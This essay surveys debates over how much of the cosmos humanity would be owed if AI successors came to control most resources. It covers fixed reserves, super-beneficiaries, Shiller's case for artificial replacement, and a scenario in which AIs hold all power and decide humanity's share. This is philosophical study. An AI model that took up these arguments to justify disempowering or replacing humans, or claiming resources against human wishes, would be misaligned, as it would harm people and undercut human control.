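# Fixed reserve or open-ended development: what humanity would be owed in a world run mostly by AI successors

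## The question and the scale of what is being divided

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to outperform humans at most kinds of work and decision-making. Even if humanity survives, control of the world's resources could then pass to its successors, meaning AI systems or beings descended from them. Some matter, energy and territory, called the human share, would be reserved for humans and their descendants. The dispute is over how large that share should be and whether it should ever grow.

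One possible settlement is a static reserve, a human share fixed permanently at about the present scale, whatever humans later want or become. The opposite is open-ended development, in which human life keeps improving with no limit set in advance. Policy writers have begun to treat the choice as a practical one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has a supplement on space governance, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* quotes that supplement on how to enforce property rights in other star systems.

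Human survival is an assumption here, and people who study AI risk disagree about how likely it is. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, treats survival with a tiny share of resources as a likely result of the present course of AI development. Technologically mature AIs could keep humanity alive and comfortable with very little of what they had, so even a slight regard for human welfare would be enough. The essay compares this with how people would probably treat an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses if sparing it were easy and safe. One reader replied with a comparison credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that the sliver of sunlight Earth needs is like a couple of dollars out of a billionaire's fortune, and billionaires do not hand everyone a couple of dollars. This is a fair objection to the forecast but a weaker one to the claim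 that humanity would be owed a share, since a person who keeps money they could easily spare may still owe it.

Writers also differ over who decides. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, imagine a genie that grants humans a single wish to rearrange the cosmos in any physically possible way, so the choice belongs to humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider humans who design the first digital minds and want an arrangement that those minds will later uphold. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the AIs have all the power and humans must accept what they are given. Humans who write the terms in advance can hope for more than humans who have nothing to trade, but most of the arguments are about the separate question of whether they are *entitled* to more.

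### Whether successors have a claim at all

Framing the problem as a division between two parties assumes that the successors have interests of their own. If they have none, nobody loses when a star goes to humans, unless the successors' works have value even with no one to enjoy them. Barring that exception, the successors could have produced almost nothing of value with the human share, and humans would have little moral reason to accept less than everything.

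Philosophers and scientists dispute whether AI systems could have such interests. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious and add that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, describes the wider split. Sebo argues for extending moral consideration to all beings that might be sentient. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the major theories of well-being imply that some existing AI systems have well-being, even if they experience nothing. Seth accepts that overlooking a conscious machine would be a serious wrong, but he concentrates on the danger of wrongly crediting AI with consciousness, which may hamper efforts to control it and divert scarce resources to the "welfare" of something that has none.

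*Artificial Persons* (2026) collects several arguments that moral standing does not depend on experience. Ladak thinks that an AI with complex enough goals and preferences may matter morally even if it is not conscious, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer hold that some moral rights do not require consciousness. If they are right, evidence about machine consciousness would not be enough to decide what successors may claim.

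Seth's worry about misallocation grows with the stakes. A mistaken welfare budget wastes some money, but a mistaken settlement between humanity and its AI successors could give nearly all the resources humanity might ever have reached to machines that feel nothing. The opposite mistake could mean treating an enormous population with real interests as equipment. The question of human development is hard only if the successors' interests count, so most participants in the debate grant, at least for argument's sake, that they do.

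### Four kinds of development

"Development" covers four things that a settlement could treat separately. Living standards are people's health, safety, comfort and free time, and the goods and services they can afford. Enhancement means changing the body or mind. It ranges from slower ageing or better memory to uploading, which means copying the structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Scientific progress is growth in what humans know and understand. Expansion is the spread of humanity beyond Earth, with the resources that brings.

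In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and some surrounding region for humans and other Earth life, and using the rest of the accessible cosmos for what they call radical optimization, the rearrangement of matter to produce as much as possible of whatever is morally valuable. This would limit some kinds of human development more than others. Living standards inside the preserve could rise, perhaps by a lot, but humans could not expand beyond it. Science would mostly continue, although they concede that the arrangement might limit future space missions and astronomy. They leave the question of enhancement largely open because they set aside cases in which humans merge with their machines.

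The four also differ in how much they take from successors. A cure for a disease, once found, takes almost nothing from anyone. Expansion takes stars and planets that successors could have used. Enhancement needs few resources at first but can come to need as many as expansion, because a given quantity of matter can support only so much computation, and a human who wanted to match the most powerful successor would need a comparable quantity. Someone can therefore defend human medicine and still object to humans settling other galaxies. Much of the disagreement looks less stark once people say which of the four they mean.

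### Frozen resources and a frozen way of life

A settlement can also fix how much matter and energy humans hold, how they live, or both.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes the first arrangement on its own. In permanent disempowerment, humanity survives but can never regain control of its wider future or of more than a small share of resources. In the essay's account, only that small share would limit quality of life. Within that share, humanity could have the best medicine, institutions and technology that superintelligent AIs know how to provide. A fixed energy supply can support steadily better lives for a long time if people learn to use it more efficiently. In a hypothetical case from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so each unit of energy would support 120 times as many months of life. Humans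 who were free to upload could get that gain without more energy if their uploads used about as little as those digital minds.

The reverse arrangement gives humans plenty of territory on condition that they remain recognizably the same. Baum and Owe's account of preservation leans this way, though it permits change within some range and only within that range. They allow that the preserve could include the whole Solar System or even the Milky Way. A stricter version would leave humanity owning billions of planets with no right to use them for anything new.

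These two freezes would restrict people at different times. A ban on new ways of living would restrict them from the first day, and someone would have to police what individuals do with their own bodies and minds. A cap on resources would only require someone to guard a border, and humans might not feel it for centuries, until the gains from efficiency ran out. Over the very long run, though, the cap is the more severe constraint. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points to the era after the stars burn out, when a small stock of matter will limit how long individuals and civilizations of a given size can last. A static reserve fixes resources by definition. It may also fix the way of life, depending on its terms, but its defenders do not always say whether it would.

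### The resource ladder

How much of a burden a human share would be depends on how much there is to divide. A convenient measure is power, the rate at which a civilization can use energy. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), total world energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, or about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, a little over 2,000 watts for each living person. For higher levels, *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) extends the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, which classifies civilizations by the starlight they could capture. The table combines Ord's figures for the two largest levels with slightly more exact ones for Earth and the Sun.

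| Level | Power in watts | Present human use as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present human energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | all of it |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 9,000 |
| Whole output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 in 2 × 10¹³ |
| Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 in 2 × 10³³ |

The steps are very uneven. Humans could multiply their energy use several thousand times before it matched the sunlight that falls on Earth. Using all of the Sun's output would multiply it about two billion times more, because almost all sunlight misses Earth. The Milky Way contains at least a hundred billion stars. Ord observes that planets, solar systems and galaxies make natural stopping points for a civilization, since it seems easier to use one level more fully than to move up to the next. These gaps may also be natural places for a boundary between humans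 and successors, and a reserve drawn at one gap would be at least a billion times larger than a reserve drawn at the gap below it.

The top level, the reachable universe, is the set of galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could still get to, even though the expansion of space is carrying them away. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how far self-copying probes could travel given this expansion, then multiplied the volume within reach by the density of bright galaxies. Probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies. At 80 percent the number falls to about 760 million, and at 50 percent to about 116 million. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes its figure of 4 billion from their paper.

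Ord puts the number of galaxies at about 20 billion. Part of the gap is because Ord counts everything that a signal travelling at the speed of light could affect, out to 16.5 billion light years. That sphere has nearly twice the volume of the one Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could cover. Most of the rest is because Ord uses a later survey estimate that includes fainter galaxies. Both calculations assume that cosmic expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

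Four billion galaxies with 10¹¹ stars each contain 4 × 10²⁰ stars, so one star is about 1 part in 4 × 10²⁰. The same fraction of the water in Earth's oceans is about three litres. Other methods give somewhat different answers. Ord's figures for power put the Sun at about 1 part in 10²⁰ of the starlight in the region, and his count of individual stars, many of them small and dim, ranges from 10²¹ to 10²³. It is hard to think of a moral argument whose success would depend on which of these numbers is used.

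For humans, though, one star is an immense amount. If about eight billion people divided the Sun's output equally, each would have more than two thousand times the power that all of humanity uses now. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives humans 0.01 percent of all resources, which in the reachable universe would come to roughly 400,000 galaxies. "A tiny share" could therefore mean a reserve at the present scale or one about 10²⁹ times larger.

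The essay *how to make the future better* points out that nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System, at the top of the ladder. Control of the lower levels still affects who gets them. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could gather enough energy in about six hours to launch probes towards every galaxy within range, if each carried a payload of only 30 grams. Whoever controls the Sun's output could therefore stake a claim to the rest within a day. An agreement that covered the Solar System but not launches from it would leave most of the property unprotected.

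### Four answers

People who have thought about this division give four main answers.

- A fixed reserve is enough, because humans can live well on Earth or in the Solar System and lose little when the rest of the cosmos goes to something better.
- Successors' needs justify freezing the human share, because some of them may be super-beneficiaries, Shulman and Bostrom's term for beings that get far more well-being from a unit of resources than a human does.
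- Successors owe humans open-ended development, because a permanent ceiling on what people can learn, become or reach is a grave loss even to people who live in comfort beneath it.
- Nobody should settle anything permanent yet, because moral understanding may improve and a bad settlement could become a lock-in, a state of affairs that persists for an extremely long time once it is in place.

The last answer is compatible with parts of the others. Someone might accept a modest reserve for the next thousand years and still want humans to hold a deferred claim, a right to more resources that successors recognize now and humans may exercise later. The reason would be option value, the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Some who take this view hope for a long reflection, a proposed safe period in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.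 A defender of the fixed reserve has to show why the boundary should stay fixed after such a period ends.

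## The case that a fixed reserve is enough

Baum and Owe's *Earth-Cosmos Binary* offers the most developed defence of a fixed reserve. It proposes preserving Earth and its surroundings and optimizing everything else. Baum's *Publications* page lists a later version of the 2022 preprint, under Baum's name alone, in the journal *Futures* for April 2026.

The wish-granting genie in the thought experiment cannot reason about morality. Humans may tell it to follow a particular moral theory, but not to work out what is good and do it. They therefore have to decide for themselves what the cosmos is for. A harder question is whether they should agree to be replaced by something superior in every morally relevant respect if everyone would die in the process. The question arises because humans are products of evolution, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also the morally best arrangement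 of the matter in their bodies.

Baum and Owe expect most people to have conflicting intuitions. It seems good to make things better, and belonging to the human species does not by itself make anyone more valuable. But human extinction also seems an immense loss, and it seems unfair to ask people to bring about the deaths of their own families. They propose that the cosmos is large enough to mostly satisfy both sets of intuitions.

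Baum and Owe leave three parts of the binary open: where the boundary lies, what the genie optimizes the rest of the cosmos for, and what happens inside the preserve. The binary is therefore a family of proposals, and a static reserve is only one of them.

In the reserve they describe, humanity could change but could not go extinct, and most of life on Earth could carry on roughly as now, with "substantial but non-radical improvements" from the genie or from advanced technology. It is unclear which improvements would count as radical. A cure for every present disease would presumably be allowed, but a lifespan of ten thousand years might not be.

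### What each side gives up

Baum and Owe mainly argue that the binary is a good moral compromise. Those who want to optimize the cosmos lose the region around Earth, and Earth life loses the chance to expand. Baum and Owe think neither side sacrifices much. The cosmos is so large that even a preserve the size of the Milky Way would leave the optimizers almost all of it. Humans would lose little, they argue, because Earth life has so far done little outside the Solar System beyond sending out five probes and observing the sky.

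The argument's claim about humans is much weaker. In 1950 nobody had done anything with Earth orbit, and billions of people now depend on satellites. The argument also compares what the optimizers get with everything they could have had, but compares what humans get with what they already have. By the first standard, humans with a small preserve would be giving up nearly all of their possible future.

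Some people would object instead that even a small reserve is too large, because a tiny fraction of the cosmos is still a great deal. An online essay, *the astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, notes that a superintelligence will have limited resources when it begins to expand, and that any it uses for people living on Earth can't be used for expansion. The essay cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that each second of delay wastes energy that could sustain up to 10²⁹ human lives.

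Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so leaving Earth its sunlight would lengthen Armstrong and Sandberg's six hours of launches by about ten millionths of a second. By Bostrom's estimate, even this delay could mean 10²⁴ fewer lives. (Reserving the whole Solar System would mean a far greater loss, unless humans let successors use the Sun for those six hours.) The loss from sparing Earth will seem trivial to someone who judges it as a fraction of the total, though it may appall someone who counts the lives. Baum and Owe take the first view, but they admit that they cannot definitively reject the case for optimizing Earth too.

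They also mention that the accounting could fail altogether if the future could contain infinite value. Taking away Earth's contribution would then leave the total just as large, and any two plans with some chance of reaching infinite value might count as equally good. They leave this problem to more technical work.

### The value of what already exists

Baum and Owe also suggest that the binary might be the best arrangement, rather than a compromise that each side considers second best. Preserving a thing and optimizing it each have finite value, but nobody can do both to the same thing, so the sensible course is to choose whichever is worth more in each region. Preservation might be worth more on Earth, which has a living biosphere and a long history, and optimization might be worth more everywhere else.

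This argument depends on existing things having a value that a better replacement would lack. Many people already think this way about their families, since parents would not exchange their child for a more talented one. Some environmental philosophers similarly value the continuation of Earth's evolutionary history. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* applies the idea to a world under superintelligence, where some things might keep a measure of autonomy "by virtue of already existing", whether or not something better could be created. This may be the most promising reason for successors to leave humans alone, because it does not require humans to be useful or especially happy.

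This reasoning may rule out too much. Some philosophers extend it to moons and lifeless planets, because the same natural forces produced them, and conclude that nobody should optimize any part of the cosmos. Baum and Owe answer that Earth is far more valuable than any other known planet, and that it would clearly be good to turn other planets into Earths.

That answer is in some tension with a border that keeps Earth life in. If more Earths would be good, Earth life seems well placed to help make them. Owe, in *Greening the Universe*, makes an environmental case for space expansion, and a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) summary, also titled *Greening the Universe*, describes the goal as filling the universe with ecosystems inspired by Earth's, which then evolve in new directions. A footnote in the preprint partly reconciles the two positions. Earth life loses the chance to expand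 only if we assume it has no part in the optimization. If the best use of the cosmos turned out to be billions of living worlds, the descendants of Earth life might be everywhere.

Preserving humanity seems more like keeping a language alive, which requires letting people alter it, than like keeping a painting unchanged in a museum. Humans have always learned new things and found new ways to live, and a preserve that stopped them would damage what it was supposed to protect. Baum and Owe accept part of this, since their preserve allows some change. The value of preservation therefore counts against freezing how people live, but it is a much weaker reason to object to fixed borders, because a culture can keep developing within them for a long time.

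### Peace and insurance

Baum and Owe's political argument is about conflict among humans, some of whom will want to build machines that surpass humanity while others will fear being replaced by them. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, has written about a possible war over whether to build such machines, and there could also be war between groups that each want to build them on their own terms. Baum and Owe worry that either war, fought with nuclear weapons, could end civilization before anyone made use of the cosmos. The binary gives people who want to build the machines nearly everything they want while keeping those who fear replacement safe.

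This is a good reason for humans to agree on a reserve while they are still the ones deciding, but a weaker reason for successors to respect one later, when humans may no longer be able to threaten anyone. It also leaves out a third camp, the people who want humanity to settle other star systems. Under the binary, they would have to give up that goal. Baum and Owe concede that a fair process would take account of everyone the decision affects, most of whom do not exist yet.

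Their other practical argument is that the preserve serves as insurance. If humans told an AI to maximize happiness and it filled the cosmos with smiley faces, the result might be worthless, but Earth would still have its people, animals and forests. The preserve also protects against moral error, because it puts two different ideas of the good into practice instead of relying on only one.

As Baum and Owe acknowledge in a footnote, the preserve gives no protection if the failure also destroys its boundary. This seems a serious exception, because an AI that badly misunderstands an instruction about happiness could just as well misunderstand one about where to stop. The preserve protects better when humans ask for the wrong thing and the machines do exactly what they asked.

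### A guarantee that lets people think

*Sanctuary for Humans*, an online essay, argues for a reserve because of its effect on human judgment. If humans control advanced AI, they will probably decide what fills the universe, and they have a powerful motive to reject any future without people like themselves, even if it would be better. The essay compares this to reasoning at gunpoint. It proposes promising everyone now alive a permanent sanctuary, on Earth or elsewhere in the Solar System, so that people who know they are safe can judge stranger futures on their merits. The sanctuary would take up at most one star system out of perhaps 10²⁴, and humanity might make a better decision about the rest.

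Countries give judges secure jobs for much the same reason. But the remedy works only if people believe the promise, and it removes only one source of bias. Someone who no longer fears death may still care a lot whether their grandchildren can leave the Solar System. In the discussion below the essay, one reader distinguishes humanity's survival from its continued control of the future, and a sanctuary secures only the first. Another reader observes that the amount of resources a person needs isn't fixed, since people today use far more than their ancestors did and live better because of it.

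The promise also covers only people alive now, so it leaves open what their descendants should have. More importantly, it sets a minimum. The sanctuary is meant to free people to think honestly about the rest of the universe, and they might conclude that humans should have more of it. A rule that humans may never have more would exclude that conclusion in advance.

### From one planet to one galaxy

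The idea of a human reserve is older than these works. Baum and Owe find early versions in science fiction, including Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005). In it, AIs occupy Earth and the inner Solar System, and humans have to move outward. Successors who wanted energy might well prefer that arrangement, since sunlight is strongest near the Sun. Baum and Owe also cite Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1998), in which AIs and enhanced humans pursue their goals in space and leave Earth to ordinary people.

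Moravec (1993) had already described such an arrangement in *The Age of Robots*. Robot companies do all the work, and humans vote to tax them and live on the proceeds. People on Earth may improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within "broad human bounds". Anyone who wants more must give up legal standing as a human, which means losing the vote, the income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In exchange, they get complete freedom in space and a payment large enough to set up a comfortable home there. Moravec also suggests that voters might let an emigrant leave behind a copy, altered so that it prefers to stay.

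The limits are for safety, because Moravec fears that humans who had turned themselves into powerful robots might trample the planet. Individuals can leave at any time, so humanity as a whole is not confined. But leaving gets more dangerous the longer people wait, because Moravec expects fierce competition in space and thinks established beings may routinely absorb humans who set out late. Any promise that humans can expand later has the same problem, unless someone protects the latecomers.

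Moravec also gives a reason people might like the reserve. The synopsis of *Robot* in his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* describes human instincts as suited to tribal villages and increasingly strained by modern life. Automation could let people stop trying to keep up. *Robots* (1999), a review in The Futurist, draws a less flattering picture from the same book, with humans reduced to the status of "animals in a nature preserve" or pets. Which picture is more accurate may depend on who holds power. In the 1993 essay, humans control the robot companies through law and taxation, whereas people living under successors would depend on the successors' goodwill.

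It is also unclear how long such a reserve would last. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* includes an excerpt from a draft book in which an expanding region of computation consumes whatever it meets and recreates it as a simulation, including entire alien biospheres whose inhabitants never notice. Moravec does not mention Earth there, but the same might happen to it.

Bostrom considers a far larger reserve, the whole Milky Way. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Häggström (2014) quotes, he imagines keeping our galaxy for humans and converting almost all the rest of the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium. Armstrong and Sandberg, and Ord, think fewer galaxies are reachable, but the argument also works with their numbers. Humans and other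 animals could thrive in the Milky Way for billions of years and could develop into "beatific posthuman spirits". Bostrom leans towards this option over converting the Milky Way too.

| Proposal | Territory | Starlight in watts | Change inside | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | Improvement within human bounds | Yes, for those who give up legal humanity |
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Earth or the Solar System | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ or 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Left open | Left open |
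| Baum and Owe | Earth and its surroundings, perhaps the whole Milky Way | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10³⁷ | Substantial but not radical | None, unless Earth life joins in the optimization |
| Bostrom | The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | Development into posthumans | Left open |

Bostrom's reserve would have about 2 × 10²⁰ times as much starlight as Moravec's. Its outer edge is fixed, but humanity could keep growing inside it for longer than the Earth has existed. Bostrom's proposal therefore doesn't support holding humanity at its present scale.

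### Whether the boundary should ever move

A boundary can be justified even if there is no good reason to keep it in the same place forever. If the optimizers lose almost nothing by giving humans the Milky Way at once, they also lose almost nothing by letting humans start with the Solar System and spread through the galaxy over millions of years. Humans would never hold more than about one in four billion of the reachable galaxies. The compromise argument therefore supports an upper limit far above humanity's present scale.

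The insurance argument counts more directly against a permanent boundary. If optimization failed and left the cosmos full of smiley faces, nearly everything of value would be inside the preserve. The obvious next step would be to let Earth life spread beyond it, but a permanent boundary would prevent that. Moral uncertainty also counts against permanence, since people who doubt their present values have reason to keep their arrangements open to correction. Baum and Owe allow that it might be wise to postpone the whole decision, perhaps through a long reflection, but they do not try to settle the matter.

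The best argument for a permanent border is political. Each side can plan around a border that nobody may reopen, while every renegotiation risks conflict. Successors could also fairly object to a border that advances over places where they already live. But a treaty could address both problems by fixing a timetable in advance and keeping the territory empty until humans need it. The successors would lose the use of one galaxy in the meantime, which is already a negligible loss under the compromise argument.

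Baum and Owe also consider more flexible divisions of space, but nearly all the flexibility is on the AI's side of the boundary. In one, an AI expanding outward from Earth discovers better methods, which make the first zone it optimized out of date. It then faces the choice that humans faced, whether to replace what exists with something superior. It can resolve this in the same way, by leaving the old zone alone and starting the improved version beyond a new boundary. Doing this once produces what they call an Earth-Cosmos Ternary, and the process could repeat indefinitely. Each new zone would make things worse for humans who hoped to expand later, because it would put more protected territory between them and open space.

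Another variant divides the cosmos into segments, not necessarily equal, and optimizes each for a different set of moral values. People would not all have to agree on what is good. This version seems the most open to human development, since a group that valued human expansion could ask for its own segment. Baum and Owe do not discuss this possibility.

Baum and Owe also suggest preserves for any living worlds found elsewhere, scattered through the optimized region. If an alien civilization turned out to have better values than Earth's, a second wave of optimization could redo everything outside the preserves, including whole galaxies. However, none of their variants enlarges Earth's own preserve.

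A more basic objection is that humans and successors should live together. Successors could help solve problems on Earth, and humans might be of some use to them, or at least interesting company as pets or historical specimens. Baum and Owe are sceptical because little of Earth would remain as it was if optimized beings moved in, and they find it hard to see much value in preserving Earth life without Earth. They add that successors who enjoyed humans as pets might enjoy a planet-sized wildlife preserve more. They accept a somewhat blurry boundary with some contact across it, but they want to keep the two regions separate.

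Their reply works against successors who come to Earth but not against humans who go to live among successors, since Earth could stay much as it was while some of its people lived elsewhere. The human share could even be a small part of the computing capacity on every settled world, available to people who had uploaded, rather than a single place. Moravec's plan already lets people leave, but on harsh legal terms. Easing those terms would do little harm to preservation, so long as the emigrants did not return with powers that endangered everyone who had stayed.

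## The case for freezing the human share because successors could use the rest better

Baum and Owe would limit the human share because humans could do well without the rest. Another argument for a limit is that, if the rest went to super-beneficiaries, these successors could produce a lot of value with every unit that humans would otherwise take.

The basic idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 attack on utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce as much total well-being as possible. He imagined "utility monsters", which gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it, so utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that AI developers might one day create such beings, and prefer the name "super-beneficiaries" because the old one could give offence. They mostly set aside the more controversial idea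 of "super-patients", whose interests would count for more than a human's equally strong interests. Their argument needs to assume only that digital minds can have at least the same moral status as humans.

### How a mind could get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to super-beneficiary status. Two of the simplest are easy copying and a low cost of living. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program quickly, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Each copy would probably need much less than a human, since it has no body to feed, house or nurse.

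Digital minds could also live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, because computer chips operate millions of times faster than neurons fire. Running faster lets a single digital mind keep turning extra resources into extra life, which a rich human can do only to a small extent. It doesn't by itself get more life out of each chip, since doubling the speed takes roughly twice the hardware. Hong (2024) notes in *Group prioritarianism* that not everyone accepts that more subjective time means more well-being.

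Successors might also use resources better by getting more pleasure from them. Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human enjoyment. Evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Designers could build successors without these limits, and might create kinds of pleasure that no human brain can produce.

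The last way successors could get more well-being from the same resources is by having minds of a different size. If well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would be better. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if well-being per unit of resources happened to peak at our size, which would be quite a coincidence.

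*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an online critique, finds weaknesses in several of these routes. Copying increases the number of digital minds without making any of them better than a human at turning resources into well-being. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. Shulman and Bostrom also give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to maintain. These objections are reasonable, but the argument needs only one large advantage to succeed.

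### Why most theories of well-being allow it

Shulman and Bostrom argue that nearly every popular theory of well-being allows for super-beneficiaries, not only the view that pleasure is all that matters. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, designers could create minds with wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would exclude such an odd desire as unreasonable, but digital minds could also want love, knowledge and achievement, as people do, and satisfy those desires in virtual reality using few resources.

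On other theories, a good life contains certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and moral virtue, whatever the person feels about them. Digital minds might understand more than any human, have more and deeper friendships, and never do anything wrong. One objection, from the online critique, is that a good life may need a balance of these goods, which a mind designed to excel at one of them could lack. But designers could aim for balance, so this doesn't seem to be a lasting obstacle.

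Theories about how to add up well-being offer humans little protection either. Hong imagines replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times the human's well-being, using the same resources. This raises both total and average well-being. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, would also count it as an improvement, because ten very good lives still outweigh one good life. If each replacement improves the world, so does repeating it until no humans remain.

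### The scale of the loss

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how much value is at stake. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ of them, so each star could support about 10²⁵ minds at a time. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars, which together could support some 10³⁸ human lifetimes in a century, or about 10²⁹ for each second of delay.

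Bostrom was estimating what is lost by settling space later, but his numbers can also be used to estimate what is lost by reserving a share for humans. He assumes that an average star could sustain about 10¹⁰ biological humans. By his numbers, a star reserved for them could instead have supported 10¹⁵ times as many digital lives, so keeping one more person alive would prevent about a quadrillion others from existing. This should trouble anyone, utilitarian or not, who thinks that a good life doesn't become less valuable because many other good lives exist, or because it comes later.

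On this argument, resources should go to whoever would benefit most from them, not to successors merely because they hold power. Those who would benefit most might be neither humans nor the machines in charge.

### Replacement

The same reasoning could also justify taking what humans already have. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives.

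Shiller starts from a view most people hold, that it is wrong to gain a little now by making things much worse for later generations, as with global warming. The wrong is hard to explain as harm to particular people, because different policies lead to different people being born. The duty must then be to avoid choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, Shiller argues, there is an equally good reason to choose the better future whenever the present generation would lose comparatively little.

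Gradual replacement could keep that harm small. Each human generation would have fewer children than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller rules out force, allows that people may have a right to have children, and calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for humanity to do, but does not insist that it is a duty.

One objection is that humans could improve themselves instead. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair ours, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The second point doesn't apply to people who upload. If the aim is to get more well-being from each unit of energy, successors have a reason to help willing humans become more efficient, which a ban on enhancement would prevent.

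Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller thinks that artificial beings could be more varied than humans, and that a "token number" of people in small communities would be enough to preserve the species. That would be far fewer people than are alive now. Defenders of a static reserve at today's scale need a reason other than efficiency, since the energy that humans use now could also do more good elsewhere. Shiller says that sceptics may treat the argument's conclusion as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

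### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources, using the preferences of a total utilitarian and of an ordinary human, but they don't recommend replacing humanity.

| Policy | Humans | Super-beneficiaries | Utilitarian score | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 0% | Not given | Best |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best | Not given |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps 90% or more as good as A |

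"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) compares three ways to divide resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could gain far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Option A gives everything to humans, option B gives everything to the super-beneficiaries, and option C gives the super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The paper favours making C more likely at the expense of both A and B, because C protects against moral error, respects different moral views, and gives both sides a reason to cooperate.

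Utilitarians can calculate how much well-being is lost by reserving resources for humans. Suppose super-beneficiaries get *k* times as much well-being as humans do from each unit of resources, and humans receive a fraction *f* of the total. Compared with giving super-beneficiaries everything, total well-being falls by a fraction *f*(1 − 1/*k*), which is never more than *f*. If humans receive 0.01 percent of resources, total well-being falls by at most 0.01 percent, even if super-beneficiaries are a quadrillion times as efficient as humans.

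The human score is more of a guess. The online critique points out that Shulman and Bostrom never properly explain it, and suggests they are assuming diminishing returns, with extra resources mattering less to people who already have plenty. A rough calculation gives a similar score if every tenfold increase in energy is equally good for humans. The reachable universe would allow about 33 such increases over present use, and 0.01 percent of it would allow about 29, or 88 percent as many. The whole output of the Sun would provide about 40 percent of the possible benefit, and a reserve at today's scale would provide none.

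Other assumptions give very different scores. If humans benefited in direct proportion to their resources, C would be only 0.01 percent as good for them as A. Bostrom took a possibility like this seriously in *Astronomical Waste*. Future technology could turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and the returns from those might not fall sharply, even if Bill Gates is not much happier today than someone with far less money. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) suggests that human values are easier to satisfy, because people would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 percent chance of a hundred. At the other extreme, humans would lose little from a freeze if they could gain almost nothing beyond what they have today, but that is hard to believe while so many people are poor and everyone ages.

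In any case, policy C doesn't support a reserve of the present size. Even if the parties divided only the Sun's output, a 0.01 percent share would be about two billion times present human energy use. The same share of the reachable universe would be 400,000 galaxies, by Armstrong and Sandberg's count.

Bostrom and Shulman later suggested several minimum shares in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They tentatively propose that everyone should have at least a "fantastically good life", with the option of becoming posthuman. They see a weaker but still plausible case for giving each person a quadrillionth of all accessible resources (about 400,000 stars), and a still weaker one for leaving existing humanity in control of a significant fraction, such as 10 percent.

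Hong tries to justify a human share without abandoning the view that well-being is all that matters. His theory, group prioritarianism, gives less weight to further gains in a group's well-being as the group's total rises. In one version, the value of a group's well-being is its square root. The best division then gives humans about 0.1 percent if super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and 0.01 percent, the same as policy C, if they are 10,000 times as efficient. With a logarithm instead of the square root, humans get half.

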